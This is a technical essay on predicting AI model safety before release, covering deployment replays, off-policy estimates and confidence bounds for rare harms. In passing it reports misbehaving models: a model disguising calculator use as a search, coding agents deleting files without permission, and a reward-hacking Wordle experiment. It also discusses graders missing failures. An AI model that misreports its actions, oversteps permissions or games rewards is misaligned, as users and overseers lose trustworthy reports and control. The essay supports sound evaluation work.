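*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays conversations at scale before it releases a model. The researchers sample recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then follows written instructions to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attachments, so its estimates do not describe those uses.

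After each release, OpenAI applied the same graders to the new model's real conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 (*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, 2026). For GPT-5.4, the forecasts did not beat assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, but they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Those are the categories a developer most needs to know about.

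The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 in its own conversations. The replayed rates should have matched the real ones, but some were far off, so the testing environment differed from the real product. Switching from GPT-5.4's conversations to GPT-5.2's changed the rates much less than the environment did. Without the errors caused by the environment, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

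That is encouraging for replays between successive versions of a model, although a factor of 2.5 could still hide a real change. The comparison covers both the different histories and any change in what users asked. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments.

These forecasts are direct estimates, not corrected with human labels. The same graders produced both the forecast and the "real" rate, so the two could agree perfectly even if the graders missed a kind of misbehaviour. Having people label a random sample of the replayed replies would turn the forecast into a PPI estimate and remove the graders' average error.

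Tools make replay harder because a coding agent may read files or call services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only connections. A GPT-5.4-based detector mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

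Evaluators outside the company can use public conversations instead. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found much larger errors for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which WildChat largely lacks.

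Anthropic used a more selective kind of replay for its Claude Mythos Preview model. According to *Claude Code*, an outside summary of the model's system card, it took internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission, and cut them just before that point. This is an efficient way to study dangerous situations, but it doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. Comparing the two models fairly also requires rerunning the old one from the same points. The sessions were chosen because it misbehaved in them, which was partly chance, so even an identical model would probably look safer on a second try.

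### When fresh responses are not enough

Labelling cannot measure outcomes that depend on a real person receiving the response, however large the budget, because a replayed response never reaches the user. People can judge whether it looks helpful, but not whether the user would have come back the next day, followed the advice or recovered from an illness. An outside evaluator may also be unable to run an unreleased model, and a company may have deleted the old prompts for privacy reasons.

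If the log records such outcomes for the old model, the developer can still use a doubly robust estimate based on the old responses, but the problems with overlap remain. The alternative is a small randomised release. If the developer assigns the new model to a random 5% of 20,000 users, the average yes-or-no outcome among those 1,000 users has a standard error of at most 0.016. The developer knows the assignment probability, every user counts equally, and each conversation's history contains the new model's own responses. However, 1,000 people use the model before the developer knows how well it works, so it makes sense to replay old conversations first.

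## Estimating safety and rare harms from logs

When the label marks harm, V is a harm rate. Overestimating it may delay a release, but underestimating it can expose users to a harmful model. Estimates from logs tend to be too low, because the logs may contain no examples of failures that only the new model has.

### Labels that record harm

Raters can prefer a harmful response. Suppose 2% of a new model's responses give dangerous medical advice in a confident, friendly tone. Raters prefer these responses to a competitor's 60% of the time, and the model's other responses 50% of the time. The new model's win rate is then 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.502. Even a perfect estimate of the win rate would put the new model slightly ahead of the competitor and would not reveal the harm.

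For this reason, some training methods collect judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness separately. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train one model on helpfulness labels and another, the cost model, on harmfulness labels. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) starts from the same separation.

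Raters produce these harm labels by choosing the more harmful of two responses, even when both are harmless or both are dangerous, so the labels do not give a harm rate. Chittepu and colleagues fit the cost model with the Bradley–Terry formula, so its scores are only relative too. To estimate a harm rate, the developer needs people to judge each response against a written definition of the harm.

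### A failure missing from the log

Suppose the new model shows a certain harmful failure in 0.5% of its responses and the old model shows it in one response per million. Other harmful responses make up 0.1% of each model's output, so the new model's true harm rate is 0.6%. The judge predicts zero harm for every response. The developer has exact weights and 100,000 labelled responses from the old model.

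The probability that the log contains at least one example of the failure is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000, or about 10%. If it contains none, the doubly robust estimate is about 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.08% to 0.12%. This interval excludes the true rate, and it is narrow because the data in the log vary little.

If the log contains one example, its weight is 0.005/0.000001 = 5,000. That record adds 5,000/100,000 = 5 percentage points to the estimate, which becomes 5.1%, with an interval from below zero to about 15%. The estimator is unbiased, since a 10% chance of adding 5 points averages out to the missing 0.5, but no single log gives an estimate close to 0.6%.

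The usual checks can easily miss the problem. If the log contains no examples of the failure, the weights average 0.995 instead of 1. That gap of 0.005 is less than two standard errors if the weights have a standard deviation above about 0.8, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 60% of the log. The log would need three million responses to have a 95% chance of containing even one example.

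A random sample of 1,000 fresh responses from the new model is far more informative, with a 99.3% chance of containing the failure. If people label all 1,000 and find no harm of any kind, the harm rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a model with a rate of 0.3% would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. This bound assumes the labellers recognise every harm. If they catch only 80% of harms, the bound rises to about 0.37%.

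### From a clean test to deployment

A rate just under 0.3% still means nearly 3,000 harmful responses per million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They forecast failures at that scale from a smaller test, even if no failures occurred in it.

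The method uses the probability that a query produces the harmful behaviour, which can be above zero even if every sampled response was safe. It estimates this probability for each test query and extrapolates from the ten highest values, assuming that −ln p follows a power law in n, where p is the probability for the worst query in n. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst query in 100, and one in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in n cuts it by another third, so it reaches 4.1 for the worst query in 100,000, which gives a forecast probability of about 1.7%.

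Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries from 900, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Their tests mostly measured the probability of a particular harmful text or keyword, which can differ from the probability that a model gives instructions someone could use to do harm. The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, so it does not cover attackers who adapt to the model.

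### Counting unseen responses as harmful

If only logs have labels, the developer can report a range that allows for what the logs do not cover. Call a response covered if its weight is at most some limit c, and let α be the share of the new model's responses that are not covered. Let L be the share that are both covered and harmful. The uncovered responses could all be harmless or all be harmful, so

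L ≤ V ≤ L + α

The developer can estimate L from the logs with the doubly robust formula, using only covered responses in both sums. Estimating α requires no labels. The developer samples fresh responses from the new model, computes their probabilities under both models, and takes the share with a weight above c. This method resembles switching, except that switching uses the judge's predictions for uncovered responses, while the bound requires no assumptions about them. In the rare-failure example with a limit of 100, the failure is the only uncovered response type, so α is 0.5% and the range is 0.1% to 0.6%. The true rate is at the upper end because every uncovered response is harmful.

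*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) derives bounds of this kind by splitting the target policy's value into a part that can be identified from the log and a part that cannot. It then calculates the second part twice, assuming first the lowest possible labels and then the highest. These worst-case ranges are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. They still need an allowance for sampling error. In one of the paper's tests, ranges widened by 0.01 at each end contained the true value 75% of the time with 1,000 records and 99% with 10,000.

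Khan and colleagues count an action as uncovered only if the old policy could never take it, but a language model could produce almost any response. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, set a threshold so that very rare actions also count as uncovered. They use a doubly robust method to estimate bounds on the difference between two treatments. The width of the bounds is the share of people who rarely receive one treatment plus the share who rarely receive the other. Lowering the threshold to cover more people narrows the bounds but increases the sampling error, so they construct confidence intervals that are valid for a whole set of thresholds at once. The analyst can then report the narrowest interval without the error that usually comes from choosing a threshold after seeing the results.

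How informative the range is depends on the size of α. The normal approximation from earlier gives these values, with s again the standard deviation of the log-ratio per token:

| Tokens | s | α, weight limit 10 | α, weight limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.04% | practically 0 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 73% | 42% |
| 800 | 0.2 | 99% | 98% |

The range of possible values can be narrow enough to use for short outputs, but for 800-token responses, the logs barely constrain the harm rate unless the developer makes further assumptions.

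One such assumption is that similar cases have similar outcomes. Khan and colleagues assume that the average outcome changes by at most K per unit of distance between cases, which limits how much it can differ between an uncovered case and the nearest covered one. They tested this on clicks from Yahoo's front page, which had shown articles at random. They simulated an old policy that never showed certain articles to certain users, then evaluated new policies that showed those users those articles in 4.3% to 16.8% of visits. An outcome model alone overestimated the new policies' click rates. At K = 1, the smoothness bounds were 74% to 92% narrower than the worst-case bounds.

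Khan and colleagues warn that these bounds become loose in high-dimensional spaces, where most points are far apart. Smoothness is as doubtful for drug doses as for mathematics and code. Khan and colleagues recommend asking how strong the assumption would have to be to support the decision. The same question is useful without assuming smoothness. For example, if L is 0.1%, α is 2% and the highest acceptable harm rate is 0.5%, the new model meets the limit only if at most 20% of its uncovered responses are harmful.

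The developer already has examples of those uncovered responses and can pay people to label some of them. If 150 chosen at random are all harmless, the harm rate among uncovered responses is below 2% with 95% confidence, so they add at most 0.04 percentage points to the overall harm rate. The upper end of the range falls from 2.1% to 0.14%, before allowing for sampling error in L. The old labels are useful here because they leave fewer responses for people to check.

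### High-confidence bounds

A related method avoids an outcome model altogether. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, compute a value that the new policy's performance exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They multiply each logged outcome by its weight and clip the product at a limit c. Outcomes cannot be negative, so clipping can only lower the average. With m the average of the clipped products, s their standard deviation and δ the allowed error probability, the bound is

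m − s √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) − 7c ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The last two terms allow for sampling error without assuming a normal distribution. The developer has to choose c without using the records used to compute the bound. In a simulated driving problem with 100,000 records, the weighted average was 0.191 and the 95% lower bound was 0.154. A standard alternative that depended on the largest possible weight gave a lower bound of −129,703.

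Such bounds can require a lot of data. In a simulator built from a company's advertising records, the old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one averaged 0.086. Thomas and colleagues needed two million user histories to establish an improvement with 95% confidence, and even then their lower bound on the new policy's average was only 0.077.

The weighted average is also provably too low on average if the log cannot contain some of the new policy's behaviour. If a label of 1 means "harmful", it therefore makes the policy look safer than it is. The developer should instead use 1 for "safe", so that the estimate errs on the side of caution, then compute a lower bound on the share of safe responses and subtract it from 1 to get an upper bound on the harm rate. In the rare-failure example, the weighted share of safe responses is 99.4%, because the missing 0.5% of weight counts as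 unsafe. With a limit of c = 1, the upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.64%, just above the true rate of 0.6%. The bound barely changes if the log happens to contain an example of the failure, because a harmful response adds zero to the safe share whatever its weight.

Normalising the weights would remove this protection, because it spreads the missing weight over the responses in the log. Adding an outcome model can also remove it, because the errors r − q̂ can be negative, and clipping the weights on negative errors can raise the estimate. Even without these changes, the lower bound on safety is nearly useless for long text. If the weights in a log average 0.01, the bound cannot exceed 1%.

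### Testing one candidate once

Developers usually choose among several candidates, which also raises the risk of approving an unsafe one. If 20 unsafe models each have an independent 5% chance of passing a safety test, at least one passes 64% of the time. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) avoids this added risk by using a fifth of the log to choose one candidate and the rest to test that candidate once. The user sets a minimum performance and an error probability in advance. If the candidate's lower bound is below the minimum, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

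They offer three kinds of bound. The one above makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and is often very cautious. The other two, based on a t-test and the bootstrap, need less data, but their actual error rate can exceed the stated one. Neither can account for a kind of failure missing from the log, since resampling a log cannot produce a kind of response it does not contain.

Doubly robust estimates have done well in this role. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports a test on the same driving problem. The agent accepted a new policy only if its estimated value, minus a multiple of the standard error, exceeded the old policy's value. With 5,000 records, the doubly robust version was at least as safe as importance weighting for the same multiple. It also improved performance much more, because importance weighting alone rejected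 policies that differed too much from the old one. Most candidates in that test were good, which favours a method that accepts more of them. In the best-of-N tests described earlier, a similar rule chose a harmful N in up to a third of runs.

Chittepu and colleagues apply the single held-out test to language models. They train a candidate under a deliberately strict limit on harm and release it only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is low enough. The test needs no importance weights because the candidate writes its own responses. But a cost model, not people, assigns the costs, so the guarantee does not cover harms that the cost model misses.

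### Can the diagnostics detect reward hacking?

A model may also look better because it has learned to exploit the reward used in training, which is called reward hacking. A low effective sample size shows that a model has changed. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used a word-guessing game to test whether a low effective sample size also shows reward hacking. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters played the game, choosing from 156 words over at most six turns. The log held 2,000 games, and 15% random exploration gave every word some chance of appearing, so the weights were exact.

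The flawed reward gave too much credit for letters in the wrong position. A separate quality score measured whether the model solved the game and how fast. A model counted as a hacker if its reward rose and its quality fell compared with a shared starting model. In the table, a rare word is one that the old model chose almost only through random exploration.

| New model | Effective sample size ÷ n | Estimated reward | True reward | Rare words |
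|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | 0.64 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 | 5% |
| Worse player | 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.355 | 12% |
| Better player | 0.03 | 0.492 | 0.492 | 1% |
| Hacker, strong | 0.00 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 15% |
| Hacker, mild | 0.00 | 0.321 | 0.443 | 16% |
| Hacker that solves more games | 0.00 | 0.507 | 0.524 | 15% |

The author had set 0.05 as the lowest acceptable effective sample size. All three hackers fell below it, but so did the better player. The worse player passed, and its estimate was accurate and below the old model's reward of 0.396, so the log alone was enough to reject that player.

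To separate the effect of hacking from that of distance, the author compared one reward-hacking model with a harmless model whose weights had a similar variance. Four of six diagnostics distinguished the two models. But none tracked the gap between reward and quality clearly better than it tracked the variance of the weights, so none passed the test for detecting hacking specifically. The share of rare words separated the harmless models from the others, but the author noticed this only after seeing the results and knows of no reason why a reward-hacking model could not use common words.

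The strong hacker shows why the label matters more than the estimator. Its estimated reward was exactly right and far above the old model's. But the reward itself was flawed, so anyone choosing by that estimate would have picked the strong hacker, which solved only 12.5% of its games, over the old model, which solved 58%.

The experiment was small, with one model, one flawed reward and a single random seed for the evaluations. Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, so the author trained the hackers to imitate a scripted player instead. The author tested only importance weighting and left doubly robust estimators for future work.

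### Which safety claims logs can support

Before looking at any results, the developer should define the harm, set the highest acceptable rate and choose an error probability. What the logs can then support depends on the claim:

| Claim | Are logs enough? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The new model is too harmful | Yes | The lower confidence bound on its harm rate is above the limit |
| One close variant is more harmful than another | Yes | Their ranges do not overlap, with uncovered responses counted as harmful |
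| The harm rate is below the limit | Only for small changes | The upper confidence bound, with uncovered responses counted as harmful, is below the limit |
| The new model has no new kind of failure | No | Needs fresh responses |
| The new model resists deliberate misuse | No | Needs fresh attacks on the new model |

Screening out harmful models works even with poor overlap, because responses missing from the log can only add to the harm already found. It requires harm labels and weights that are not too large. If inflated weights lead to a wrong rejection, a fresh test can reverse it. Ranking works best for variants that differ little from the logging model, such as those with slightly different sampling settings for short answers, or best-of-N with a small N.

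Approving a new model for long answers will nearly always require fresh responses from it. If no harm is found, the number of randomly chosen responses that must be labeled is about three divided by the limit on the harm rate, so a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000. The developer should plan to label more, because a single harmful response fails this test, and a model that is safe enough can still produce one. With a limit of 0.3% and 1,000 labels, a model whose true rate is 0.1% would produce no harmful responses only 37% of the time.

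Showing by random sampling that a harm occurs less than once in a million responses would take three million responses, all labeled free of that harm. The developer instead has to search for the prompts most likely to cause the harm and test the new model on those.
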